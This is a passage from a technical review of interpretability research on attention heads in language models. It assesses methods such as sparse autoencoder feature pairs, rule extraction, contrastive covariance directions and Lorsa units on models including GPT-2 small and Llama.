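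In a second experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10, the layers with the clearest induction heads. At equal error, one SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. They took this as significant evidence that representations in attention extend across layers. But the reduction could also come from the residual stream, which heads use to calculate their values. Information that persists there from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in both sets of values even if the heads use it for different purposes.

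### What would count as an example?

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. Jermyn worked on both this paper and the 2025 one, and their positions are compatible because the 2025 comparisons measure how compactly a whole layer can be described. A confirmed example would be one behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Luger and colleagues do not count a group of heads that help a model decide where to break a line as an example, because each head is interpretable on its own, even though their joint behaviour is complex.

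Many of the candidates don't meet this standard. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small units to replace attention layers, with only a few units active at each token. About a quarter of the units drew on several of the original heads. In Pythia-160M, one unit that performs induction for the word "you" is split almost equally between two heads. But both heads visibly perform induction, so this looks more like duplication.

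As further evidence that several heads can share a job, He and colleagues point to heads with several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues explain why such heads are not enough to show this. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. But a head writes in many directions, so it can keep its functions separate without help from other heads.

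*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are needed on any input. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, and one pair of them detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". This is direct evidence about how the weights are organised, but it doesn't show that the individual heads are uninterpretable. The query weights of a layer serve all its heads, so a piece that reads a widely useful feature will span heads even if each head uses the feature for its own purpose.

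*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines how heads interact in a model trained to learn from examples in its input. The second-layer heads appear interchangeable on average, each giving the correct token about 80% of its attention, but their attention can differ considerably on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention while leaving the others active often makes the model perform worse, which would be surprising if each head served only to find the correct token. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition.

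*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* shows how such a division of labour could depend on the softmax. The model's two heads learn opposite rankings of the tokens, and each head attends mostly to the highest-ranked token present. If two important tokens appear, each head attends to a different one, so neither is missed. To explain this, a researcher would have to compare the scores of competing tokens within each head and then compare the two heads. Luger and colleagues doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, necessarily capture what happens in real heads.

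### Testing sets of heads

An automated search that removes one head at a time can discard a head that matters. A small effect may mean that the head is irrelevant, that another head replaced it, or that its contribution was already being cancelled. The effect also depends on how the head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the size of the change to the signal varies with the prompt and with whether a component is set to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt. Two searches could therefore disagree about the same head.

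Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method avoids this by starting from a set that a researcher already considers important. If that set has three heads, the method needs 284 evaluations, two for reference and two for each of the 141 remaining heads.

Finding the backup heads depends on starting from the right set of heads. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, no better than chance. Even with the right set, the eight highest-ranked heads gave only a partial explanation. Adding them to a circuit without backups reduced the gap between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24.

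## How many feature pairs are there, and how many matter?

After choosing a head, a researcher still has to find which feature pairs drive its attention. The number of candidate pairs depends on whether the researcher wants to describe the head in general or explain what it did on one prompt.

A general description has to cover every pair in the dictionary. With 16,384 features, each head has 16,384², or about 2.7 × 10⁸, pairs, because any feature can occur on either side of a pair. An open-source SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, which gives 6.0 × 10⁸ pairs per head. With an SAE of this size at every layer, the model's 144 heads have about 8.7 × 10¹⁰ pairs.

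On a single prompt, only the active features contribute. If 100 features are active at each token, every attention score contains 10,000 feature-feature terms. A head computes 5,050 scores in a text of 100 tokens, so the heads of GPT-2 small together produce

$$5{,}050\times144\times10{,}000\approx7.3\times10^{9}$$

terms. A computer can work through them quickly, but someone reading one term per second would need about 230 years.

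A larger dictionary adds no terms on a prompt if the number of active features stays the same. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of terms, and doubling the length of the text nearly quadruples it.

### A long list from a small head

An attention head has far fewer parameters than pair coefficients. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and a head has 64, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have 49,152 parameters each, or 98,304 together. With the 24,576-feature dictionary, there are 6,144 pair coefficients per parameter.

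To see where the extra numbers come from, let the columns of $D$ be the feature directions. The table of all coefficients for the head is then

$$C=\frac{(W_QD)^\top(W_KD)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Each feature has a query vector and a key vector, each with 64 numbers, and each coefficient is the dot product of one query vector and one key vector, up to a constant. The table of coefficients is long because the dictionary has many features, and a dictionary with more specific features makes it longer. If one "title" feature and one "first name" feature explain why a head attends to names, the interaction takes one pair. If a larger dictionary has ten features for different titles and a hundred for different first names, the same interaction in the same head takes 1,000 pairs.

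The table has rank at most 64, so a computer can store it compactly. It can still be hard to read, because a reader needs a table with few large entries, and a low-rank table can have large entries everywhere. Even a rank-1 table has no zeros if every feature has some effect on both sides.

Low rank can even make the list longer. Suppose a head should attend from each of 1,000 names to an earlier mention of the same name. The ideal table has a 1 for each of the 1,000 matching pairs and a 0 for the other 999,000. But that table has rank 1,000, so a head of dimension 64 can't produce it. Any table of rank $r$ satisfies

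$$\sum_{f,g}C_{fg}^2\;\ge\;\frac{\big(\sum_f C_{ff}\big)^2}{r}.$$

If all the matching pairs have a coefficient of 1, the right-hand side is 1,000²/64 = 15,625. The matching pairs supply only 1,000 of this, so the squares of the other coefficients must add up to at least 14,625, which makes their typical size (the root mean square) at least 0.12. The head may still work well, because the softmax gives little attention to scores far below the highest. But the list of pairs includes up to 999,000 small coefficients that have no meaning of their own.

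Low rank alone doesn't provide a short description of a head's attention, which depends on which directions the head uses. An experiment by Franco and colleagues supports this. In the heads that Pythia-160M uses for IOI, they rotated the singular directions at random but kept the singular values, and therefore the rank. After this, a few directions no longer accounted for most of the relative attention. Before the rotation, the largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

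### From pairs to rules

One way to shorten the list is to keep only the pairs that affect the head's output. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton try this in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They train an SAE on the output of a single head, then look for rules that predict when each of the SAE's features, called output features, is active.

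Let $u$ be the direction that the SAE uses to detect an output feature. Leaving out biases and errors, the feature's activation at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\sum_k a_{k,j}\,V(k)\Big),\qquad V(k)=u^\top W_V\,d_k,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $V(k)$ is the value score of input feature $k$, and it measures how strongly $k$ promotes the output feature once the head attends to its token. The output feature is active when the head attends to tokens with high value scores, and the feature pairs determine whether it does. This gives three kinds of rules:

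- A skip-gram rule such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" promotes an output. The query-side feature for "speaks" draws attention to the city, and the city has a high value score.
- An absence rule such as "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English" suppresses an output. "Montreal" draws attention too, but has a low value score.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two things occurs more often.

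Each output feature has 24,576² candidate pairs. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key-side features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query-side features with the highest pair coefficients. This leaves 10,000 pairs, or about one in 60,000.

They rank these candidates in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the pair coefficient by the value score and needs no text. The gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair coefficient by an extra number $m$, set to 1, and measures how much a small change in $m$ would change the output feature's activation, averaged over some training texts. A pair whose features never occur together in those texts gets a gradient of zero, however large its coefficient. But both rankings start from the same 10,000 pairs, so the gradient-based ranking can't include a pair that the weights have already excluded.

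### How well do the rules predict?

Friedman and colleagues tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each head's output and sampled 100 of its features. For each sampled feature, they collected the texts on which it was most active and an equal number of random texts on which it was inactive (100 of each according to the paper's main text, 150 according to its appendix). They predicted that the feature would be active on a text if the text matched at least one of the feature's skip-gram rules.

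Precision is the share of these predictions that were correct, recall is the share of active cases that the rules found, and F1 combines the two. Both precision and recall depend on how many rules the description is allowed. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based ranking, but its precision was lower. F1 was generally lower in later layers, where features also needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features may partly explain this.

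The test is lenient. Half of the texts are positive, so a rule that always predicts "active" has an F1 of 0.67. The positive texts are the strongest examples, and random negative texts seldom resemble them. A rule that fires on "If … then" may therefore look precise only because few of the negative texts contain both words. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of test favours recall and ignores how strongly a feature is active. They also set precision to 1 when a description never predicts "active", which inflates the precision of descriptions with very few rules.

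A hundred rules is short for a machine-made description of one output feature, but GPT-2 small would have 294,912 output features if every head had an SAE of this size. At 100 rules each, describing them all would take about 29 million rules, roughly twice as many as there are numbers in the model's query and key matrices.

Some features need far fewer pairs. One feature in the first layer is active on "then" after an earlier "If", and a single pair explains most of its behaviour. Another is active in texts about cars. Its rules pair words such as "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with later words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". Its list of rules is longer but still easy to follow, because each rule works independently.

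### Distractors and counts

The candidates for skip-gram rules are key-side features with high value scores, so the list tends to leave out features that suppress an output. To find these, Friedman and colleagues take an output feature's strongest pair, with query-side feature $q$ and key-side feature $k$, and search for a distractor $k'$ that attracts $q$ more strongly than $k$ does but has a negative value score.

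One output feature in the first layer is normally active on "com" at the end of a web address, when the head attends to the earlier "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, it suppresses the feature, mainly by taking attention away from "://". The pair coefficient with "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" does little to reduce the output directly.

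The paper is inconsistent about how common distractors are. The figure is over a fourth of features in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority in the results section. The first two figures apparently both describe the first layer. The appendix shows that distractors become more common in later layers, so "majority" may refer to all layers together, but that would not explain the difference between the abstract and the introduction.

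These figures all count distractors found in the weights. With 24,576 input features to search, it isn't surprising that one often meets the two conditions, but that feature may rarely appear in the same text as the pair it disrupts. The distractor was present in 5% to 25% of real texts that matched the skip-gram pattern. When it was present, the output feature was less active on average.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether distractors cause the suppression by taking texts that activated features in the first layer and adding one to four copies of the word that most strongly triggers the distractor to the beginning. The output feature became less active with each additional copy. Any added word takes some attention, so a neutral word would be a useful comparison for judging the size of the drop. Still, the direction of the effect fits the absence rules. Someone who reads only the texts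 on which a feature is most active would probably miss such a rule, because those texts mostly lack the distractor.

Counting rules are harder to find automatically, and Friedman and colleagues report only a few examples. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. A head can count in this way if it attends to the first token by default. Suppose the first token and each "games" have the same score and the other tokens get almost no attention. One "games" then receives 50% of the attention, two receive 67% together, and four receive 80%. An output feature that activates only when "games" receives more than 60% of the attention would be active only from the second "games" onwards. The same feature pair produces the attention to every "games", so no ranking of pairs would reveal the count.

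### When one pair is not enough

The skip-gram rules assume that one feature at each token decides whether a rule applies, regardless of which others are active there. Friedman and colleagues point out that position could break this assumption. For example, the "If" and "then" features might add 3 to the attention score, while a pair of position features subtracts 4 when the words are far apart. The rule predicts that the output feature is active at any distance, even though the head attends only when the words are close.

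Pairs can also work together. Suppose two pairs each add 2 to a token's score, and its only rival has a score of 3. With either pair alone, the token gets 27% of the attention, but with both it gets 73%. The right rule requires both pairs, but either one alone passes the test. Kamath and colleagues found two pairs adding to the same score in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, so this could happen in a real model. Searching for rules with two pairs would take a lot of computation, since even the reduced list of 10,000 candidates forms about 50 million combinations.

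Another assumption is that the key-side feature that attracts attention also promotes the output. This fails for a head that always attends to the previous token. Such a head might activate an output feature whenever the previous word is an adjective. It attends to the word because of its position but copies the information that it is an adjective. The search starts with the 100 highest value scores, so the position feature would probably never become a candidate. Similarly, the answer-selecting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to a token because of its "correct answer" feature but copy the letter "B" from it.

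If the two roles could have different features, each rule would be a triple, with one feature at the query position and two at the key position. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 1.5 × 10¹³ such triples. In an individual case, a researcher can avoid searching through them by analyzing the QK and OV circuits separately, but then has to work out how the two resulting lists of features are related.

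Later layers are also harder to describe. In the first layer, researchers can read input features as words or positions. The inputs to a later layer are products of earlier rules, so a full description would need chains such as "[a] … [b] … [c] → d". Even these chains would be only approximate, because there are MLPs between the layers.

### Ranking pairs without any text

A ranking by weights can cover a whole dictionary without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng do this for Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B. For each head in the next layer, they calculate the coefficient of every feature pair and then apply the softmax across the dictionary, as though each feature were a token:

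$$\alpha_{fg}=\frac{e^{B(d_f,d_g)}}{\sum_m e^{B(d_f,d_m)}}.$$

A feature is a "query specialist" if it gives more than 95% of this simulated attention to ten key-side features in at least one head. This is demanding because, with 16,384 features, ten equal coefficients would have to be about 10 higher than all the others. A "key hub" is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention from its ten strongest query-side features in at least one head.

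Both types occur at every depth, but each feature plays such a role in only a few heads. In the two Gemma-2 models, the counts also rise and fall every two layers. This matches their design, which alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate its layers this way and doesn't show the pattern.

Liu and Deng then removed each of these features on the real prompt that activated it most. For comparison, they removed an ordinary feature of similar size at the same position. In 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, removing a query specialist changed the attention from its position 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the ordinary feature, going by the median in each set. Removing a key hub changed the attention its token received 9 to 37 times as much.

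Researchers can therefore use the weights to find features that strongly affect attention. The experiment is weaker evidence about individual pairs, because it measures how much attention changed, not whether the predicted partners caused the change. The simulated softmax also makes every feature in the dictionary compete at once, which never happens in a text.

Some of the features that matter most for attention may also be hard to name. Liu and Deng separated out the features that promote a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen". In most layers of the Gemma-2 models, these features were less involved in attention than the rest. In the early layers of Llama, however, features that recognise a coherent group of input words could be more involved. A ranking by weights may therefore pick out features that people can interpret only with examples from real text.

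*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 project from Lee Sharkey's stream in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, gives two reasons not to assume that the feature pairs with the largest coefficients matter most. One is that a coefficient doesn't reflect how active the features usually are. A pair with a coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.5 to a score if both activations are 1, while a pair with a coefficient of 0.05 adds 4 if the activations are 10 and 8. Ranking these two pairs by coefficient would put them in the wrong order.

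The other reason is that the features in a pair may never occur together, or may never occur with the key before the query. Training doesn't penalize a high coefficient for such a pair. The model might even save space by giving similar query and key vectors to the features in such pairs, so a high coefficient can be a harmless side effect of compression.

### Learning which pairs to drop

Ranking by data avoids these mistakes but still takes the dictionary as given. The 2024 project instead trains the dictionaries to explain attention, then learns which pairs it can drop. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that trained SAEs with a sparse mask over feature pairs, a description that fits this project.

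In the first of two training steps, one sparse dictionary predicts a layer's queries and another predicts its keys. They are trained so that the attention weights calculated from their predictions match the original weights. Unlike an ordinary SAE, which is trained to reproduce the whole residual stream, these dictionaries can ignore information that the layer's attention doesn't use. They can also ignore differences between low scores that the softmax reduces to almost nothing.

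In the second step, every head $h$ has a table $M^h$ of pair coefficients and a mask $m^h$ of the same size, which starts with a 1 in every cell. Leaving out biases, the score is

$$s^h_{ij}=\sum_f\sum_g a_{f,i}\;m^h_{fg}\,M^h_{fg}\;a_{g,j}.$$

Training now penalises both errors in the attention weights and non-zero values in the mask. The mask keeps a pair only if removing it would make the weights noticeably less accurate. Because training penalises errors in the weights rather than the scores, the mask can also drop a pair such as "story × story", which adds the same amount to every score and so leaves the weights unchanged.

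The project applied the method to three layers of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, so the tables for a layer's 12 heads had about 69 million entries in total. After training, only 25,000 to 51,000 entries remained, less than 0.1%.

That percentage is misleading because most of the features had died, meaning that they were never active. A pair with a dead feature costs nothing to remove. The numbers of live features give a better idea of what the mask achieved:

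| Layer (counting from 0) | Live query features | Live key features | Entries with two live features, all 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 |

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* estimates in a footnote that the mask removed 80% to 90% of the entries among live features. The counts in the table imply that it removed at least 89%. Either way, dead features account for most of the reduction from 69 million, and the mask cuts the remaining entries by a factor of roughly five to sixty.

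The small number of live features may be the more important finding. It could mean that attention in a layer uses only a few hundred features, although the project also lists poor training as a likely cause. Only 14 to 20 features were active at a time in each dictionary, so a score would have at most about 400 feature pairs before masking, compared with 10,000 if each side had a hundred active features.

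Replacing the original attention weights with the reconstructed ones barely harmed the model's predictions. This is a weaker test than it seems, because removing the attention pattern also did relatively little harm compared with removing other components. In the layer that contains name movers, the method found a sensible feature pair for IOI, with a key-side feature for names. The same pair was the most active in both a name mover and a head that suppresses copying, so it explains why both heads attend to names but not why their effects differ.

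Many of the features and pairs remained hard to interpret, and they were active on a larger share of tokens than ordinary SAE features are. The table of pairs helped to interpret one query-side feature that was active very often and whose examples had been confusing. Its strongest partners included a key-side feature that is active only on the first token of a text, which suggests that the query-side feature makes several heads attend to that token by default.

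The remaining list is too long to read. At one minute per pair, reading 25,000 to 51,000 pairs would take 400 to 850 hours for one layer of a small model. The method also has to build the full table before shrinking it. With 16,384 features in each dictionary, the mask for a layer of 12 heads would have 3.2 billion entries. The project lists the growth of this mask as a possible obstacle to using larger dictionaries.

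### Is it enough to read the largest terms?

On a single prompt, the obvious shortcut is to read only the top of the sorted list. Kamath and colleagues work from such lists, and call their overall method "somewhat brute force". The shortcut fails if the many small terms add up to more than the few large ones. In this invented example, a head has 10,000 terms for each of two tokens:

| | "Sally" | "Tom" |
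|---|---|---|
| Ten largest terms | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 |
| Other 9,990 terms | 9,990 × (−0.0002) ≈ −2.0 | 9,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.0 |
| Score | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention weight from the ten largest terms alone | 73% | 27% |
| Actual attention weight | 12% | 88% |

A researcher who read only ten terms for each token would wrongly conclude that the head prefers "Sally", when it actually attends to "Tom". The researcher would see no reason to read the small terms for "Sally", because each is 2,500 times smaller than one of the large ones.

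So many small terms can easily have the same sign, because a head has few dimensions and many unrelated features have to share its directions. Suppose that along one direction in the head's space, 100 features at the query position each have a component of 0.014 and 100 features at the key position each have a component of −0.014. Each of the 10,000 products is about −0.0002, and together they lower the score by about 2.

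Software can at least detect the problem. Subtracting the terms on the short list from the known full score shows how much is missing. A better check is to recalculate the attention weights from the short lists for all key positions and compare them with the real weights. In the example, this would show that the ten largest terms predict the wrong token.

The share of a score that the top pairs cover is harder to state, because the terms can be positive or negative. If the terms are 5, −4 and 0.5, the score is 1.5. The largest term is 333% of the score, and the two largest by absolute value add up to 67% of it. A useful figure would have to be based on the attention weights or on the sum of the terms' absolute values.

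There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for feature pairs. The nearest evidence comes from Franco and colleagues, who counted how many singular directions it takes to reach a token's relative attention. In the heads that Pythia-160M uses for IOI, one to four of the 64 directions were typically enough by the end of training. In GPT-2 small, a few directions were also enough in most cases over 128 prompts, though the number varied between heads. Some heads in Pythia had no short decomposition.

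These counts are probably optimistic because, like Franco and Crovella's earlier ones, they leave out terms that cancel each other. Each singular direction's term also combines contributions from every active feature on both sides, so it doesn't correspond to a single feature pair. In the "Sally" example, thousands of tiny terms could appear as a single term of −2 if they all lay along one singular direction. A reader would then see that something had lowered the score of "Sally", but would still have to find out what the 200 features behind it had in common.

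## Can a few directions or learned components replace the list of feature pairs?

If thousands of feature pairs act along one direction in a head's space, a researcher could look for that direction instead of listing the pairs. The singular vectors of a head's weights are candidates, but many have no readable meaning. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start by choosing a property, such as the category of a word, and use examples to find the directions through which a head matches it. Their method requires no feature dictionary and no training.

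### Matched and mismatched keys

For each query $q$, the method takes two keys. One, $k^+$, shares the chosen property with the query, and the other, $k^-$, does not. Otherwise the two should be alike. Averaging over many examples gives two square tables and their difference:

$$C^+=\mathbb E\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big],\qquad C^-=\mathbb E\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big],\qquad \Delta C=C^+-C^-.$$

Each entry in the two tables shows how one coordinate of the query varies with one coordinate of the key. Anything unrelated to the property is the same in both tables, so it cancels in their difference, $\Delta C$. The SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that carry the property in query space and in key space. Lee and colleagues define the property's rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total.

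Suppose a head has only two dimensions, and words differ in category ($z=1$ for fruit, $-1$ for vehicles) and in number ($w=1$ for singular, $-1$ for plural). Let the query be $(2z,\,w)$ and the key $(z,\,3w)$. If the query and key agree in number somewhat more often than not, so that the product of their $w$ values averages 0.5, then

$$C^+=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},\quad C^-=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

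The head also matches words by number, but that part cancels, which leaves one direction for category.

The difference $\Delta C$ is also related to competition between tokens. Summing its diagonal and dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ gives the average amount by which the matched key's score exceeds the mismatched key's, here $4/\sqrt2\approx2.8$. Anything that raises both scores equally, like the "story" pair in the earlier example, cancels out. The singular values are less direct evidence, because a query direction and a key direction can vary together but still be perpendicular, and then they add nothing to the score. Experiments on the attention weights therefore have to confirm that a recovered direction matters.

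The cancellation requires examples in which the product of the $w$ values has the same average for matched and mismatched keys. If the average were 0.8 for matched keys and 0.2 for mismatched ones, the lower right entry of $\Delta C$ would be $3\times(0.8-0.2)=1.8$, and the method would count number as part of category.

### A test with known answers

Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task. Each of 16 tokens has one of ten labels and two hidden properties, each made up of several random signs. A separate query token has the same two properties as one of the 16, encoded differently, and the head has to find the matching token and report its label. In a second version, the properties are continuous numbers.

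When the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method recovered the rank of each. For a property made up of three signs, the queries and keys both fell on the eight corners of a cube, and the query corners lined up with the key corners. The researchers then swapped key coordinates in the recovered directions between the token that the head should attend to and one other token. Swapping the coordinates for both properties moved all the attention to the other token. Swaps in random directions moved much less attention, but this comparison is less informative when the properties fill nearly the whole head, because a random swap then exchanges almost the entire key.

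The method failed to recover the ranks when the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, so that the head packed both into shared dimensions. Even when a head had enough dimensions, in the continuous version it treated each coordinate of a property independently, so what the researchers had defined as one property functioned as several. The method finds the property a person has defined, whether or not the head uses the same unit.

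### Categories and boxes in Llama

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They used 2,000 prompts and the three heads that did this most clearly. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1, meaning that it took up a single direction. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved far more attention from, say, a fruit to an animal than swapping along five random directions. It didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

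The other case uses prompts such as "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?", but with nine objects and nine boxes. Earlier work had found that models solve this partly by order (the jam came second, so the answer is the second box) and partly by the identity of the object. The researchers isolated order by always asking about the same object but changing its place in the list. They isolated identity by putting a different object in the same place, such as a pen instead of the jam.

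Order usually had rank 2 or 3, and identity 9 or 10. The ranks levelled off when Lee and colleagues varied the number of objects per prompt, which suggests that a rank of 9 doesn't simply reflect the nine objects in each prompt. With only two or three dimensions for order, nine places in a list can't all have perpendicular directions, so a match for one place must partly extend to others.

Swapping the order directions or the identity directions alone moved some of the attention to another box. Swapping both moved most of it, while random swaps of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers tested only the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They also ran both sets of swaps on Qwen 3-4B Instruct but present those results as charts without further analysis.

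### How much of a score do the directions cover?

Because an attention score is linear in the query, splitting the query splits the score. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order directions, project what remains onto the identity directions, and keep the rest:

$$q=q_{\text{order}}+q_{\text{identity}}+q_{\text{rest}}.$$

Each part's contribution to a key's score is its dot product with the key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. A prompt with nine boxes then gives 27 numbers, three for each box, which is few enough for a reader to compare all the competing boxes at a glance. Pairs of SAE features could give 10,000 terms for every box.

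The researchers show this split for one sentence. The head relied more on identity than on order, but this may be because identity has more directions. The order part also gave a high score to one wrong box and the identity part to another, mistakes that would be easy to miss in the attention weights. Some of each score remained unexplained, and part of that remainder could come from a third mechanism known from earlier work, in which the model has already computed the answer and searches for that box directly. Lee and colleagues do not report an average over many prompts, so the example doesn't establish how much of a typical score the two properties cover. The split also depends on which property the researcher projects first, because any direction the two share counts towards that one.

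The larger limitation is that a person has to choose which contrast to test. To apply the method to the Aunt Sally prompt, a researcher would have to suspect that kinship matters and write prompts with and without aunts. Nobody would have thought to test for rhyme in the "gleam" and "dream" example before seeing where the head attended. Lee and colleagues say the natural next step is a version without human supervision. They expect this to be difficult because the components would have different ranks, and because several could produce the same visible behaviour, which would make them hard to tell apart.

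### One partner for every feature

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the components automatically. In "QK diagonalization", which their April 2025 update presents as work in progress, one encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Each query-side feature may interact with only one key-side feature, the one with the same number:

$$\hat s_{ij}=\sum_{f=1}^{n}p_f(q_i)\,r_f(k_j).$$

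Here $p_f$ and $r_f$ are the activations of the $f$-th feature on each side. A dictionary of 24,576 features would need 24,576 interactions per head instead of 600 million. Training applies the softmax to these scores and compares the result with the head's real attention weights. Penalties keep the number of active features low.

The encoders have to group features, as a person reading feature pairs does by hand. If "title before a name" interacts with both "first name" and "surname", the method needs a key-side feature that covers both. A head that matches colours to objects could pair "yellow" with "things that are yellow". If such groups overlap, the method may need several nearly identical features.

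The SVD already writes a score exactly as a sum of this kind with $d_{\text{head}}$ terms, so the method is only useful if far fewer terms are active for any two tokens. When Jermyn and colleagues used a single number on each side, which makes every interaction rank 1, they struggled to keep the number of active terms that low while matching the attention weights to within their target normalised error of about 0.25.

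In almost every variation, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, however many features the researchers allowed. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were mostly dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer, the other features stayed active but cancelled out, with half adding to the scores and half subtracting. Adding features did not reduce the error, although it does in an ordinary autoencoder. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the design was at fault and that no reasonable number of rank-1 features can reproduce how attention forms, but they could not rule out a problem with the training.

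The induction features were readable and often matched more than repeated tokens. Some matched surnames, syllables in words that start with C or K, or words for directions. Induction probably suits the method because it pairs one thing with the same thing elsewhere, so each token needs only a few of the thousand features.

The team then turned to features of higher rank, which produce a short vector on each side and take the dot product of the two. A single such feature could represent a family of matches, but a person would have to interpret several dimensions together. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that a sum of rank-1 heads can't approximate every real head well.

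### Replacing the attention layer

Contrastive covariance and QK diagonalization both leave out the OV circuit. Jermyn and colleagues found preliminary signs that where a head attends and what it copies are linked, which would be a reason to learn both together. Their first attempt was a wide attention layer with many heads, trained to produce the same output as the original layer. A penalty on each head kept it simple:

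$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The exponent $\beta$ determines whether the penalty favors one head or several. Suppose $\beta=0.75$ and every singular value is 1. Two unrelated rules, each with one direction in its QK circuit and one in its OV circuit, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 as separate heads and $(2\times2)^{0.75}\approx2.8$ as one head, so the penalty favors separating them. A copying rule that matches along ten directions and copies ten others has a penalty of $(10\times10)^{0.75}\approx32$ as one head. Splitting it into 100 heads with one direction on each side would raise the total to 100, so the penalty favors keeping it in one head. In practice, the team found some heads that performed induction or followed simple word rules, but the results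 were messy and they could not resolve the training difficulties.

In Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, He and colleagues fix the size of the pieces in advance. A Lorsa unit is a small attention head that reads one number from each token and writes along one direction. If $w_v^h$ is the direction that unit $h$ reads and $w_o^h$ the direction it writes, then

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j),\qquad \hat y_i=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K}z_i^h\,w_o^h.$$

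Only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ contribute at each token. Training minimises the difference between $\hat y_i$ and the output of the original attention layer.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Units active at a token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Dimension of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
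| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Each unit's activity is a single number, computed as a sum over tokens, so it is easy to see which tokens it came from. On the prompt "36+62=", three units help Llama's attention move the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active when the number lies between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. The only number that fits all three conditions is 36. Another three units identify 62 in the same way.

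He and colleagues also had a language model describe the units and predict their activity from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons with SAE features across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other fifteen. Scores for both methods fell in the later layers.

### Why the QK circuits stayed large

Ideally, a unit's QK circuit would also have only one dimension, so it would multiply one query direction by one key direction, much like a single feature pair. He et al. tried smaller QK circuits in Pythia-160M while keeping the number of parameters fixed, so smaller circuits meant more of them. Performance fell sharply when the dimension was below 64, the original head's dimension. It also suffered badly when there were fewer separate QK circuits than heads in the layer.

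They therefore kept the QK circuits at full size and had groups of units share them, with 64 units per circuit in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Sharing limits the number of parameters. A 64-dimensional QK circuit needs 128 parameters for every dimension of the residual stream, or two per unit when 64 units share it. One-dimensional circuits without sharing would also need two per unit.

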